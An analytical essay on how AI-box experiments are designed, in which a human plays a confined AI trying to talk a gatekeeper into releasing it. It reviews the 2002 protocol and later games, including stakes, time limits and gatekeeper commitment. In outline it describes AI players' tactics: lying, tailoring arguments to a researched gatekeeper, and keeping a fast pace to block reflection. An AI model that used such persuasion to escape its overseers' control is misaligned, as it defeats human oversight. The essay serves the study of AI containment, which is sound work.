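# Protocol design for AI-box experiments with human gatekeepers

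## The dispute, the two roles and the original rules

An AI box is a sealed computer system whose AI can affect the outside world only through one narrow channel, usually a text conversation with the people in charge of it. Engineers who do not know whether a new AI is safe can keep it sealed, question it, and open the box once they are satisfied that it is. An AI-box experiment tests the human part of that arrangement. One participant, the AI player, plays the confined AI and tries to get out. Another, the gatekeeper, is the only one who can let the AI out and tries to keep it in. They talk by text for an agreed time, usually at least two hours. Release means that the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides, within the experiment, to let the AI out.

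Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, ran the first two experiments in 2002 and then wrote a set of rules, the 2002 protocol, as a guide for anyone who wanted to repeat them. At the time he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### What the two sides disagree about

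The protocol begins with a short dialogue between two unnamed people. The first proposes keeping an AI in a box. The second replies that the box might hold an AI less clever than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than people do, would talk its keepers into letting it out. The first doesn't believe this, because a person can keep saying no whatever the AI says. The second replies that the AI would make the person want to say yes, then offers a test in which the gatekeeper gets $10 if the AI player fails.

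The dispute is over whether someone who has firmly decided to refuse will still be refusing at the end, whatever the other party has written in between. Nobody in this exchange doubts that the gatekeeper is able to type "no", and no experiment could show otherwise, because even a gatekeeper who releases the AI was able to refuse up to the last moment. The first speaker predicts that the gatekeeper will keep refusing, on the grounds that they can't imagine an argument that would work. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a person can fail to imagine an argument that exists.

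The plan also allows for the AI's release. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, announced the two runs to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radically extending human abilities through technology, and one subscriber, Michael Wiik, asked what such a test could prove. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied on 7 July that he was addressing people who intended to build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", his word for an AI that is benevolent towards humans. Because the AI is supposed to get out by persuasion, the keepers must listen to it and be able to tell a sound case for release from one that is merely persuasive. A gatekeeper who would never release the AI would keep the box secure but have no use for most of what the AI could offer.

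Another subscriber, Colin Hales, objected from the opposite direction. He thought that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to go on proposing bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI that learns about the world before it goes into the box. He wrote that these proposals become moot if one can show that the humans cannot keep the AI in. This is why the experiment grants the advocate of boxing a perfect box. The AI player cannot tamper with hardware, networks or locks, so only the gatekeeper can fail, although a real AI might well get past those other barriers without asking anybody.

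### From one release to a transhuman AI

No transhuman AI was available in 2002, so a human had to play the role. The argument meant to show that a result with a human also applies to a real transhuman AI is roughly as follows.

1. An advocate of boxing says: once I have made up my mind, nothing that even a transhuman AI could write would get me to release it.
2. That same person, as gatekeeper, releases the AI after a text conversation with a human.
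3. So at least one conversation exists that persuades this person, and the claim in step 1 is false of them.
4. A transhuman AI could produce any conversation that a human can produce, so it could have persuaded them too.
5. Other people, including those who would guard a real AI, are enough like this gatekeeper for the same to hold of them.
6. So a box that relies on a human decision is not secure.

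An experiment tests only step 2. Step 3 follows from it, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim, but only if the gatekeeper really held the claim and was really trying to refuse. If someone says "nothing could persuade me" out of bravado and then gives way, the result shows only that the boast was false. The cryptographer Hal Finney raised this doubt on 8 July. He found the results fascinating but wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had been. They had said that they were firm, but he asked what consequences they imagined would follow if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all.

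Step 4 depends on the pretended situation being close enough to the real one. A more capable mind could write the same words as the human playing the AI, but their effect also depends on the reader's situation. The gatekeeper in the experiment knows that a human is typing and that saying yes will not release a real AI. The same text might have less effect if an actual AI sent it to someone who believed that a mistake could be catastrophic. It might also have more, since a real AI could offer real benefits and the AI player can offer only imaginary ones. The experiment cannot settle which of these differences matters more.

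The largest leap is step 5, together with the unstated move from "sometimes" to "reliably". On the forum Felicifia in 2011, the user DanielLC took Yudkowsky's point to be that if a human can occasionally convince someone, a superintelligent AI would do it consistently. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, replied that "it doesn't follow", and that Yudkowsky was only trying to persuade people that escape is more likely than they think. Arepo thought it quite conceivable that some people would be clever or stubborn enough to hold out even against a far superior mind. DanielLC asked how anyone could be confident that a few extra safeguards would stop a superintelligence when a human can succeed without them.

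Arepo is right about the logic. Step 1 is an extreme claim, and an advocate of boxing can easily replace it with a more modest one, such as that carefully chosen and trained gatekeepers would very rarely release a dangerous AI. One release does not refute a claim about rates. DanielLC's question still matters because the modest claim needs its own evidence, and people's confidence that they would refuse can no longer provide it. Anyone who has seen an equally confident person release the AI has less reason to trust that confidence. This is a real result, but a much smaller one than step 6, and Yudkowsky himself called the outcomes "strictly anecdotal evidence".

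A release is also stronger evidence against the boxing advocate's position than a refusal is for it. A refusal shows only that one human failed to persuade the advocate in one two-hour session, and a transhuman AI might still succeed.

### The two runs

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky played the AI both times. The handicap, the sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper does not release the AI, was $10 in the first run and $20 in the second. The only other rules the players had agreed on beforehand were that the conversation would stay secret and last at least two hours.

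Both gatekeepers released the AI. In his announcement of 6 July, Yudkowsky listed the four messages about Russell's run and the three about McFadzean's on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. He labelled each gatekeeper "experimenter" because at this stage the person guarding the box was supposed to be the one finding something out. A few days later, a subscriber remarked that Yudkowsky had talked his way out both times and asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky did not dispute the remark, but he refused the request.

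The second run lasted around four hours. Finney had marvelled that firmly committed people could change their minds in just two hours, and Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that McFadzean had not given way in that time. A gatekeeper has to listen for only two hours, so McFadzean was still talking long after he could have stopped and kept the AI in. That makes it harder to attribute his decision to the obligation to stay, and easier to suppose that something in the conversation had engaged him. But tiredness may also have played a part after four hours of intense exchange, and the outcome alone is consistent with either explanation.

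Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after these two runs, from his experience of both, so it is unclear how far they followed it. He reports that he voluntarily kept to the AI player's rules both times. He doesn't report the same for the gatekeeper's rules, and wishes he had thought to specify them earlier. In the Felicifia discussion, Arepo noticed this gap and reasoned that it could only have made the AI player's task harder. That is plausible, because most of the gatekeeper's rules remove ways of avoiding the conversation. Without them, a gatekeeper could have set impossible conditions or brought in a committee, though both gatekeepers let the AI out whether or not they tried anything like this.

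### One session under the 2002 protocol

Suppose Anna has argued on a public forum that a box would hold a transhuman AI, and that she cannot imagine what such an AI could say to change her mind. Ben offers to play the AI. They announce the test on the forum and state the handicap, say $20. Then they agree on a minimum time. Yudkowsky advises AI players to ask for at least two hours, since typing is slower than people expect. They also compare clocks, which he recommends because of his experience with time zones.

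Anna opens a channel on Internet Relay Chat, an early system for live text conversation. After Ben joins, she makes the channel secret and invitation-only. Unless they have arranged a more unusual scenario, she plays a person who knows the AI project intimately and understands at least as much as Anna does about the theory of self-improving AI. This character has the power and the right to release the AI. Whether an AI could talk a night janitor into lending it a telephone is a different question. Anna decides alone. She may raise objections that she attributes to imaginary friends, but she may not consult real friends during the session or make the AI address an imaginary committee.

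Once the conversation starts, Ben may argue however he likes. He may lie, and he is free of the ethical limits that normally apply to persuasion, so Anna cannot know whether his AI is honest, even if it appears to be. But he may not use real-world rewards or threats to persuade her. Although his AI can promise Anna's character unlimited wealth, Ben cannot promise Anna herself a hundred dollars or arrange for somebody else to pay or threaten her, which leaves the handicap as the only real stake.

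Anna may resist however she likes. She can use good arguments or bad ones, repeat a flat refusal throughout, or even drop out of character. But she has to keep talking to Ben until the minimum time is up. She cannot put on some music and walk away, or announce that her character will destroy the hardware the moment the AI asks for freedom. Ben cannot lose before the time is up unless he concedes, which he can do at any point, for example if an emergency requires the two of them to be able to trust each other.

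The rules let Ben decide certain facts of the story, which blocks some of Anna's natural moves. If she demands a cure for cancer, he can say he has provided one, and within the story it is real. If she asks for a week to think, he can say the week has passed. If she inspects the AI's source code, he tells her what she finds, on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI could have rewritten it. He also decides the AI's history, so she cannot declare that its makers designed it to be hostile. She can accept every fact he invents and still keep the AI in the box.

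Ben wins only if Anna actually decides to let the AI out. He does not win if her character accepts a blueprint for a machine that, in reality, would obviously let the AI escape, or if he tricks her into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question. If they disagree about what a rule means, he can try to persuade her, but she decides.

The powers are divided deliberately. Ben controls almost every fact inside the story, which prevents a gatekeeper from using the story to avoid the argument. Anna controls the verdict, which gives outsiders some reason to believe a reported release. Wiik had worried that the AI player might lie, starting with his promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, because the gatekeeper has to write to the list and admit the release. He added that if an AI player could obtain that consent,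 it would itself show something.

When the minimum time is up, Anna may stop or continue for as long as Ben can hold her interest. If she has released the AI, she posts a message saying so, with her digital signature if she has one. If she has not, Ben posts the result and pays her the $20. Under the outcome-only reporting rule, neither reveals anything further about the session unless both agree.

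### Experiment and role-playing game

The experiment is much like a role-playing game, and on 8 July Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who ran such games himself, suggested running it as one. A well-made setting would give the players stronger reasons to keep the AI in, and the game could include a committee of gatekeepers or an audience. Playing over the internet would be easy to document, but a group in one room would interact faster and in more complex ways, so he proposed seating the humans together and connecting the AI player by computer.

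Yudkowsky was interested in the results but asked people who did this to report it as role-playing. He wrote that a role-playing game should give each side a reasonable chance of success. The experiment does not have to, because a finding that the AI player could never win would also have been "a fair answer". Under the 2002 protocol, too, the parties are trying to resolve a disputed question, and nobody should adjust the rules to make the contest close. Yudkowsky also suspected that a role-playing game would let the AI win by planting a Trojan horse, a gift with a hidden means of escape, which does not count as a win in the experiment.

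This is a sound design principle. If organisers changed the conditions whenever one side kept winning, the results would mostly reflect their sense of balance. But "a fair answer" claims slightly too much, because wins by AI players are stronger evidence than losses. If AI players never won, that would answer whether humans can talk their way out under these rules, but it would settle very little about transhuman minds, which were the subject of the dispute.

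Sandberg did not accept the description of role-playing. He replied the next day that good sessions with experienced players need no winners or losers. In his current game, one player had just taken the part of Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, whose aims had nothing to do with those of the other characters. Sandberg was interested in what happened when those aims collided. He thought the AI case should likewise be studied to understand this kind of situation, without rooting for either side.

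Sandberg's conditions for a Trojan horse describe a very different test. The AI could only exchange information. It might hand over a program and suggest that the humans run it, but it could not run the program itself or stop them from examining the code for years. He ruled out hand-waving, such as an AI that claims to fire neurons in a listener's brain with its voice. The 2002 protocol is much harsher on the gatekeeper. When Anna asks for time, it passes in a single line of text, and Ben decides what her inspection of the code finds. Sandberg's conditions would have given the humans back patience and independent checking, two of the defences that a real team would count on most.

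Those defences are irrelevant to the narrow claim that Yudkowsky wanted to refute, because a person who says "I can always just say no" claims to need neither of them. They may be most of what matters to a laboratory deciding how to guard a real system, and Sandberg's version would be more useful for that purpose. Its report would also have to include the log, the full text record of the session, because readers would need it to learn what happens when a confined AI and its keepers come into conflict. Yudkowsky needed to report only the outcome, and he kept both logs secret so that readers could not look through them and conclude that they would have held out.

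## Choosing the participants and setting the stakes

Yudkowsky kept the logs secret, so outsiders can judge a release by little more than who the gatekeeper was and what that person stood to lose. A release is harder to explain away when the gatekeeper was a firm opponent with money at risk than when they were an indifferent volunteer with nothing at stake.

### Whom Yudkowsky would play

After the two runs of 2002, Yudkowsky announced that he would play only against people who were advocating an AI box as part of their own strategy for dealing with transhuman AI. They also had to say that they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them to release it.

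By Yudkowsky's later account, he had already asked for something like this before the second run. McFadzean had told him that the first gatekeeper's decision proved nothing. Yudkowsky asked McFadzean whether he believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him. McFadzean thought about it and said he couldn't imagine anything such an AI could say to make him release it. Yudkowsky agreed to the bet only after hearing that answer.

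The rule suits the claim under dispute, because only someone who claims to be immune to persuasion can refute that claim by giving way. If a passer-by with no opinion about AI lets the AI out, advocates of boxing don't have to reconsider, since the passer-by never claimed to be immune and may never have thought about what could go wrong. An advocate who lets the AI out disproves their own reason for trusting the box.

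The same rule makes the gatekeepers a poor sample of people in general. They had taken a position on a question that hardly anyone had heard of in 2002, and they volunteered to have it challenged. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. People who have announced that nothing could persuade them have a reputation to protect, which should make them more stubborn. But they also take transhuman AI seriously enough to argue about it at length, while a person who finds the subject silly might type "no" until the time is up. An advocate of boxing also normally intends to release an AI that turns out to be safe, so the AI player can try to convince them that it is. That approach would not work on someone who wanted every such AI destroyed, but such a person would not meet Yudkowsky's first condition.

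Arepo proposed guarding a real AI with a panel of people who hold sharply different convictions: an optimist who expects AI to solve all our problems, an extreme sceptic who thinks the situation matters very little, a firm religious believer, an atheist, and someone picked at random from the general population. If anyone suspected the believer of wavering, another believer would replace her. Presumably an argument that persuaded one of these people would not persuade the others. A laboratory could learn more about staffing from such a panel than from Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, but advocates of boxing would not consider their view refuted if the sceptic let the AI out.

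In October 2008, after he had stopped playing, Yudkowsky invited other people to try, and asked would-be gatekeepers whether they believed that no human-level mind could persuade them to release the AI, or that not even a transhuman AI could. This improves on the original policy. Anyone who holds the second belief must also hold the first, and a release to a human player refutes both. But many people hold only the first. If they release the AI, they learn only that they underestimated human persuaders, because they already agreed with Yudkowsky about transhuman ones.

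### Three games for thousands of dollars

Yudkowsky broke his own admission rule when people began offering him large sums, such as $5,000, if he could convince them to let him out. In his 2008 account, he says these challengers seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

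Gatekeepers released the AI in both games played for pocket money, but in only one of the three played for thousands of dollars. This is weak evidence about the effect of the stakes, because five games are very few and other things changed along with the money. The later gatekeepers held a different belief about transhuman AI, and they had come forward because they were willing to pay for the experience. Yudkowsky could only lose money in 2002, but in the later games he could earn a good deal of it.

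A wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, suggests another explanation: Yudkowsky won against his own followers and lost against outsiders. It offers no evidence about the loyalties of the three later gatekeepers, one of whom did release the AI. The article also quotes Russell Wallace, one of the two who refused, who says he took the question of release seriously throughout but was never close to letting the AI out.

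The one later win still suggests that a stake in the thousands does not guarantee that the gatekeeper will refuse. Checking that the challengers could afford to lose was decent, but it also limited how much the stake could hurt. None of the three games bears directly on the original dispute, because a curious challenger who already suspects that a transhuman AI could persuade them has made no claim that a release could refute.

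LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, reports that Justin Corwin also played the AI repeatedly and, like Yudkowsky, persuaded gatekeepers many times but not every time. This second-hand summary does not describe what his gatekeepers believed or stood to lose. It supports the conclusion that Yudkowsky was not uniquely able to persuade gatekeepers, but little more.

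### How committed the gatekeepers were

Yudkowsky's policy depends on what gatekeepers say about themselves. Finney, who had doubted the commitment of the first two gatekeepers, proposed that the gatekeeper hold a public conversation with third parties before the session. The third parties would ask why the gatekeeper wanted to keep the AI in and what would follow from a change of mind, and they could suggest further reasons for refusing. Finney argued that a release would be much more impressive if people could read the transcript and see how firm the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky promised to suggest this the next time he set up the experiment, and he added it to the protocol as a reader's recommendation, which the players may ignore.

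An interview of this kind would record what the gatekeeper believed while the outcome was still open, so nobody could claim afterwards that the gatekeeper had never really cared. Gatekeepers would probably find it harder to abandon a position after defending it in public and collecting other people's best reasons for it than after merely stating it. That helps if the aim is to refute a strong claim, because it removes that excuse, but it is a drawback if the gatekeeper is meant to resemble an ordinary laboratory employee. The transcript would also help the AI player by showing what the gatekeeper cares about.

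Eleven years later, the LessWrong user Tuxedage tried to quantify a gatekeeper's beliefs. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* (2013) reports estimates that SoundLogic, an experienced gatekeeper, gave before and after a game. SoundLogic had won all his earlier games but released the AI in this one. *I played the AI Box Experiment again!* (2013), which Tuxedage published three weeks later, reports the answers of two gatekeepers who had refused to release the AI, one called Alexei and one anonymous. Some of the questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. An oracle AGI is one that only answers questions.

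| Estimated probability | SoundLogic (released the AI) | Alexei (refused) | Anonymous (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuxedage will win this game (asked before) | 1%, or 10% after hearing about his earlier games | 2% | under 1% |
| An oracle AGI would win against me | 30% before, 99–100% after | 99% before, over 99.9% after | 50% before, over 80% after |
| An oracle AGI would win against an average person | 70% before, 99–100% after | not reported | 80% before, over 99% after |
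| Tuxedage would win against an average person (asked after) | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Somebody will create AGI this century | 40% before, 60% after | 80% both times | 5–10% both times |

SoundLogic would not have met Yudkowsky's conditions. He couldn't imagine the kind of argument that might move him, but he called this a glaring hole in his knowledge and gave an oracle AGI almost one chance in three of succeeding. The advocate in Yudkowsky's dialogue treated the same lack of imagination as a reason for confidence. Tuxedage admitted that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played against people who believed that they could lose to an AGI, and he wasn't sure that he had changed anything.

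Most of the jump from 30% to nearly 100% follows from the result, since someone who has just been persuaded by a human should expect a far more capable AI to succeed almost every time. The answers about the average person are more revealing. Before playing, SoundLogic thought that an oracle AGI would beat an average person 70% of the time but him only 30% of the time. The anonymous gatekeeper's estimates were 80% and 50%. Both considered themselves much harder to persuade than other people, and a box with a human gatekeeper relies on this kind of self-assessment.

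The anonymous gatekeeper's estimates rose even though he had kept the AI in. Before the game, he gave Tuxedage less than a 1% chance of beating him. After winning, he gave Tuxedage a 90% chance against an average person. Several hours with a determined persuader may well be good evidence of what persuasion can do, whoever wins. But Tuxedage himself raised the possibility of "post-purchase rationalization", the habit of thinking well of something because one has paid for it. He had also asked the questions himself, of people he had just spent hours trying to persuade. SoundLogic even became more confident that somebody would create AGI this century, explaining that he now understood Yudkowsky's thinking better and rated Yudkowsky's chances of success more highly. A game about persuasion is very indirect evidence for that prediction, and the change makes it harder to rule out that shared enthusiasm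 caused the other increases.

For these reasons, estimates made before the game are more useful than those made after it. They would be even more useful if the players published them in advance, together with the handicap. AI players should also publish their estimates, since they can be just as overconfident. Tuxedage lost to Alexei after giving himself a 90% chance of winning, though he made that estimate before agreeing to a rule change that favoured the gatekeeper. He also lost to the anonymous player, against whom he had given himself an 85% chance.

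### Strangers, acquaintances and housemates

The 2002 protocol doesn't limit how well the two players may know each other. Tuxedage had a personal policy of playing only strangers, because he was afraid of ruining friendships. He also advised gatekeepers not to play against friends. A friend can tailor arguments to the gatekeeper better and is more likely to get the gatekeeper's sympathy.

Choosing a stranger as gatekeeper protected both players' friendships and made secret cooperation less likely, but it did not stop Tuxedage from learning about SoundLogic before their game. He looked into SoundLogic's moral views, opinions on AI and personality, partly through second-hand information. When asked afterwards what share of his arguments he had tailored to SoundLogic, Tuxedage answered "High".

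Whether an AI player's personal knowledge of the gatekeeper spoils the test depends on the claim being tested. People who say that nothing could persuade them have made no exception for an AI that knows them well, so an informed AI player may fairly refute them. If the game is meant to be realistic, it matters whether a real AI would have similar knowledge. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes releasing an AI played by Ra, a housemate who knew Datawitch well. Datawitch points out that a real AI would also know its gatekeeper well if it could read years of private chat logs. But an AI that knows only what its makers have put in the box might know nothing about its gatekeeper, and a game between housemates would then give the AI player an unrealistic advantage.

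Familiarity can also help the gatekeeper. Tuxedage made an exception to his policy for Alexei, whom he knew slightly, partly because of the stakes. He expected the acquaintance to make winning easy, but he misread Alexei's personality, while Alexei was more familiar with his methods. He concluded that knowing each other may be "a mutual handicap". A commenter on Datawitch's account had won easily as gatekeeper against a friend in about 2015, but wouldn't offer to play strangers, because he and his friend had observed unspoken norms that the rules do not require. An AI player who wants to keep a friend may hold back, so a gatekeeper's refusal to release the AI in such a game is weak evidence of resistance.

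The skill of the AI player matters for the same reason. Alexei had advertised for an opponent who had already played the AI at least once, won or lost, because he was fairly sure of winning and didn't want to waste his time. A better reason for this sensible filter is that almost anyone can refuse a beginner, so a refusal is more informative when the AI player is good.

### What the players pay

The handicaps in the first two runs, $10 and $20, are too small to matter much to most adults, but it is useful that only the AI player can owe money. This gives the gatekeeper a small reason to refuse and no financial reason to give in.

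The ban on other payments and threats protects that arrangement. If Ben could offer Anna $21 to release him, she would be a dollar better off than if she refused and collected a $20 handicap, and the result would show only that she took the larger payment. A larger handicap would make bribery more expensive but not impossible, and outsiders would still have to take the players' word that they followed the ban.

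The protocol also mentions an even bet as a more severe handicap for the AI player, although Yudkowsky wondered why the AI player would need one. In an even bet of $20, the gatekeeper gains $20 by refusing and loses $20 by releasing the AI. The decision therefore makes a $40 difference to them, twice as much as with an ordinary handicap of the same size, which makes the AI player's task harder. However, an even bet lets the AI player make a profit on average if they win more than half their games, while with an ordinary handicap they can at best break even.

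In 2013 the gatekeepers paid the AI player. SoundLogic offered Tuxedage $20 to play and $40 more if he won. Tuxedage then raised his price to $300 plus $450, hoping to discourage further challenges, but he kept receiving offers. He accepted the two highest bidders, Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, at $300 plus $750. After those games he asked for $3,000 plus $3,000 and hoped nobody would agree.

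| Arrangement | If the gatekeeper refuses | If the gatekeeper releases the AI | Cost of releasing rather than refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2002 | receives $10 | receives nothing | $10 |
| McFadzean, 2002 | receives $20 | receives nothing | $20 |
| Even bet of $20 (proposed variant) | receives $20 | pays $20 | $40 |
| SoundLogic, 2013 | pays $20 | pays $60 | $40 |
| Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, 2013 | pays $300 | pays $1,050 | $750 |
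| Datawitch against Ra | nothing | nothing | $0 |

Only the stakes in the last column give the gatekeeper a reason to refuse to release the AI. Alexei's $300 could not affect his decision once he had agreed to pay it whatever happened, although it may have made him take the game more seriously. He said he began to think much harder about how the AI might win once his money was at stake. The fee also determined who got to play. An auction selects curious people who can afford to play, and they may be content to lose if the game is interesting. SoundLogic thought the experience was well worth his $40.

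When a gatekeeper pays for losing, the AI player could secretly return the money, and the two could stage a release that cost neither of them anything. To address this suspicion, Tuxedage donated the proceeds of the SoundLogic game to MIRI (the later name of Yudkowsky's institute), though he could still have repaid SoundLogic from his own pocket. The donation also made losing less painful for anyone who approved of MIRI's work. A charity that the gatekeeper disliked, or one with no connection to AI, would have made the stake a stronger reason to refuse to release the AI.

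### Money in place of a catastrophe

Several commenters on Datawitch's account objected that a gatekeeper in a game has too little reason to refuse. One pointed out that Datawitch knew releasing Ra would not unleash a malign superintelligence, and asked how the result could apply to someone who believed it might. Another suspected that gatekeepers give in because they don't really care about keeping the AI in, or even want it to win so that people will take AI safety more seriously. The second commenter offered to play as gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, risking $10,000 to $100,000 against an AI player's $1,000 to $10,000.

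On those terms an AI player would profit on average by winning more than one game in eleven. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept. If nobody did, that might mean that AI players doubt their abilities, or only that few have $1,000 to spare. The offer did visibly make people more careful about what they claimed. After the bets appeared, a participant who had been thinking of ways to manipulate a gatekeeper said they didn't really expect to succeed.

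Datawitch and Ra played without a stake because $20 is irrelevant to Datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, and Ra could not have afforded a handicap large enough to matter. A fixed sum puts different pressure on different people, so researchers who wanted comparable games would have to scale the stake to each gatekeeper's means. Datawitch says that both of them took the game seriously anyway, and argues that the low stakes should be weighed against the gatekeeper's easier task, since the game lasts hours instead of years and the opponent is only human. But Datawitch concedes that the easier task is not guaranteed to offset the low stakes.

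Prisons seem to show that higher stakes can make people harder to persuade. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, probably couldn't talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours, because guards rarely let anyone go, even prisoners who are cleverer than they are. It finds the results of the games suspect for that reason. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a participant called Arenamontanus passed on the same comparison from a colleague, and added that a jail is a system that punishes disloyal jailers and checks their decisions, and that a system can be much harder to persuade than a person.

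That explanation makes the prison a poor argument against the reported releases. A guard who opens a cell breaks the law and may go to prison too. The 2002 protocol gives the gatekeeper both the ability and the right to release the AI, and no guard has that right. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the gatekeeper has the physical ability but not the right, which would be much closer to a prison. Money would be a reasonable substitute for punishment in such a game, because a fine and a lost job are both personal losses that people can weigh before they act.

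A fine is a poor substitute for a catastrophe, and a larger sum would not solve the problem. Every gatekeeper who releases the AI pays the fine, even if the decision was sound, whereas a catastrophe follows only if the AI is dangerous. A real gatekeeper who has become convinced that an AI is safe has no reason left to refuse, but Alexei would have owed $750 more even if Tuxedage had given him a perfect proof of safety. A high stake therefore mainly rewards gatekeepers for ignoring the case for release, which a real gatekeeper would have to judge.

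To model the real danger, the stake would have to depend on whether the AI was safe. Before the session, the AI player could draw a card that determined whether the AI was safe or dangerous, and seal it in an envelope. The gatekeeper would then pay heavily for releasing a dangerous AI and a smaller amount for refusing a safe one. Nobody would fear for the world, but the payments would reward good judgement instead of stubbornness. Yudkowsky's opponents said that they would refuse whatever the AI told them, so this design would test a different claim from his experiments.

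## Minimum duration and the right to stop

A stake gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse, but refusing is easy for someone who has not heard the case for release. The gatekeeper must therefore stay for a minimum time, usually two hours, and listen to at least part of that case. After that, the gatekeeper may leave with the AI still in the box, but a gatekeeper who stays can still be persuaded.

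Two hours is the minimum time the gatekeeper must keep talking, although players often treat it as a time limit for the AI player. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarizes the rules as giving the gatekeeper an automatic win after two full hours. Datawitch, the gatekeeper in that game, went on to talk for about four hours and released the AI.

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015) describes a game in which the LessWrong user pinkgothic played the AI against a role-playing partner called Tarwedge. They began at 16:48, and pinkgothic announced that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. Tarwedge released it about two minutes after that deadline because he had forgotten to check the clock. The AI had already lost under the announced deadline, but not under the 2002 protocol, since Tarwedge was still talking. An outsider who later reviewed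 the session counted it as a win. Players can avoid this ambiguity by writing down a minimum duration and, if they want one, a maximum.

### An unequal clock

Ben, the AI player, wins if any one of his arguments persuades Anna, the gatekeeper. If each argument had a 5% chance of persuading her, whatever had come before, the chance that she had released the AI after eight arguments would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. It would be 56% after 16 arguments and 87% after 40. The 5% is invented, and real arguments are not independent. Tuxedage planned his to reinforce one another, and a gatekeeper may get better at refusing with practice. But a longer minimum helps Ben unless Anna's resistance grows as the session goes on.

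Before the minimum time is up, the gatekeeper can refuse as often as she likes without ending the session. The rules let her end it early only by releasing the AI. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, by the LessWrong user Double, describes an attempt to use this duty to stay to put pressure on the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil. The attempt failed, and Double forfeited. A commenter objected that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down. Double agreed, and explained that the aim had been to win. The objection is a good one, because a gatekeeper giving in just to get out of a chat is very little evidence about whether words can persuade someone who is free to leave.

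A minimum duration makes the protocol less simple, but it prevents Anna, the gatekeeper, from leaving after the first greeting. If she left then, she would have kept the AI in the box without testing her belief that nothing it wrote could change her mind. An advocate of boxing who makes a claim about every possible conversation has to sit through at least one. The choice of two hours is arbitrary.

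### Ways of not listening

Requiring Anna to stay would be pointless if she could ignore Ben, so Yudkowsky ruled out the obvious ways of doing so, such as putting on music or holding out for a working cure for cancer. He also banned her from threatening to destroy the AI for arguing, but only until the minimum time ends, so she could make that threat in the third hour.

These rules do more to keep Anna present than to keep her attentive. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, his 2008 account of the games, Yudkowsky quotes a sceptic who boasted that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Tuxedage thought the 2002 protocol allowed this, and his own 2013 ruleset requires the gatekeeper to read and answer without multitasking. His reading of the older rules is debatable. They require the gatekeeper to remain engaged, which seems to exclude browsing, but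 they also let the gatekeeper decide what they mean. Either way, the sceptic's plan would win him the $10 without testing his belief, because he would be paying little attention to the AI's arguments.

Other gatekeepers have used up the time while participating fully in the conversation. One AI player, who lost after 2 hours and 20 minutes, complained about having to deal with a bureaucracy. The gatekeeper would reply that the law forbade a proposed test, or check with an imaginary colleague and come back with another question. The AI player estimated that everything took three times as long as it should have. Tarwedge also tried to use up the time, and pinkgothic found that he set the pace for two of their two and a half hours.

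Replying slowly is a fair way for a gatekeeper to resist, because real institutions are slow, often on purpose, and a boxed AI would have to deal with them. But under a fixed minimum duration, a slow gatekeeper hears less of the AI's case than a quick one. If a report gives only the outcome and the length of the session, their refusals look equally hard to sustain.

### A week that passes in one line

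Ben may skip the week that Anna asks for, because otherwise a gatekeeper could ask for a century and fall silent. However, the rule treats the week as a fact inside the story, like the cure for cancer. The cure only has to exist in the story, but Anna needs real time to think, and skipping the week gives her only as long as it takes to read Ben's reply.

In a real week, the gatekeeper could sleep, reread the log and find the step in the argument that had bothered her. She could also show it to a colleague who had not spent the afternoon talking to the AI. During the session she can only imagine consulting other people, so their advice can be no better than her own.

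Tarwedge's game shows how much a break could matter. As pinkgothic understood him afterwards, he had run out of arguments for keeping the AI in the box, or had become too confused to recall them. People in that condition often recover overnight. Pinkgothic thanked him and wrote that he would make a great gatekeeper in real life, where he could step away, breathe and consult others. Tuxedage relied heavily on a fast pace against SoundLogic to try to keep him from considering each point carefully. This is much easier when the AI player can answer a request for time with one line of text.

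Anna can still refuse after the skipped week. The rule is fair to an advocate who claims to need no time for reflection, but unfair to the more sensible gatekeeper whose policy is never to make an important decision on the same day as the conversation. To test that policy, players could split the minimum time over two days and let the gatekeeper reread the log in between, perhaps with one adviser who has promised to keep it secret. This would take more of everyone's time and give Ben a night to prepare, though a real AI would have that night too.

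### How much argument fits into two hours

In a 2013 game, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper and Fjoelsvider, a regular in the LessWrong chat channel, played the AI. Fjoelsvider conceded after 80 minutes, when Tuxedage persuaded the AI to stay in its box. The log came to 7,066 words, or about 88 words a minute for both players combined. At that rate, a two-hour session would produce about 10,600 words. If each player wrote half, the AI player would have about 5,300 words to make the whole case for release, which would take about 35 minutes to say aloud.

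Before his game against SoundLogic, Tuxedage prepared a script of 30 to 40 lines of argument. He estimated that he would have time for seven or eight at best. In a two-hour session, each line would then get 15 to 17 minutes and 1,300 to 1,500 words from the two players combined. At that rate, the whole list would have taken between seven and a half and eleven and a half hours.

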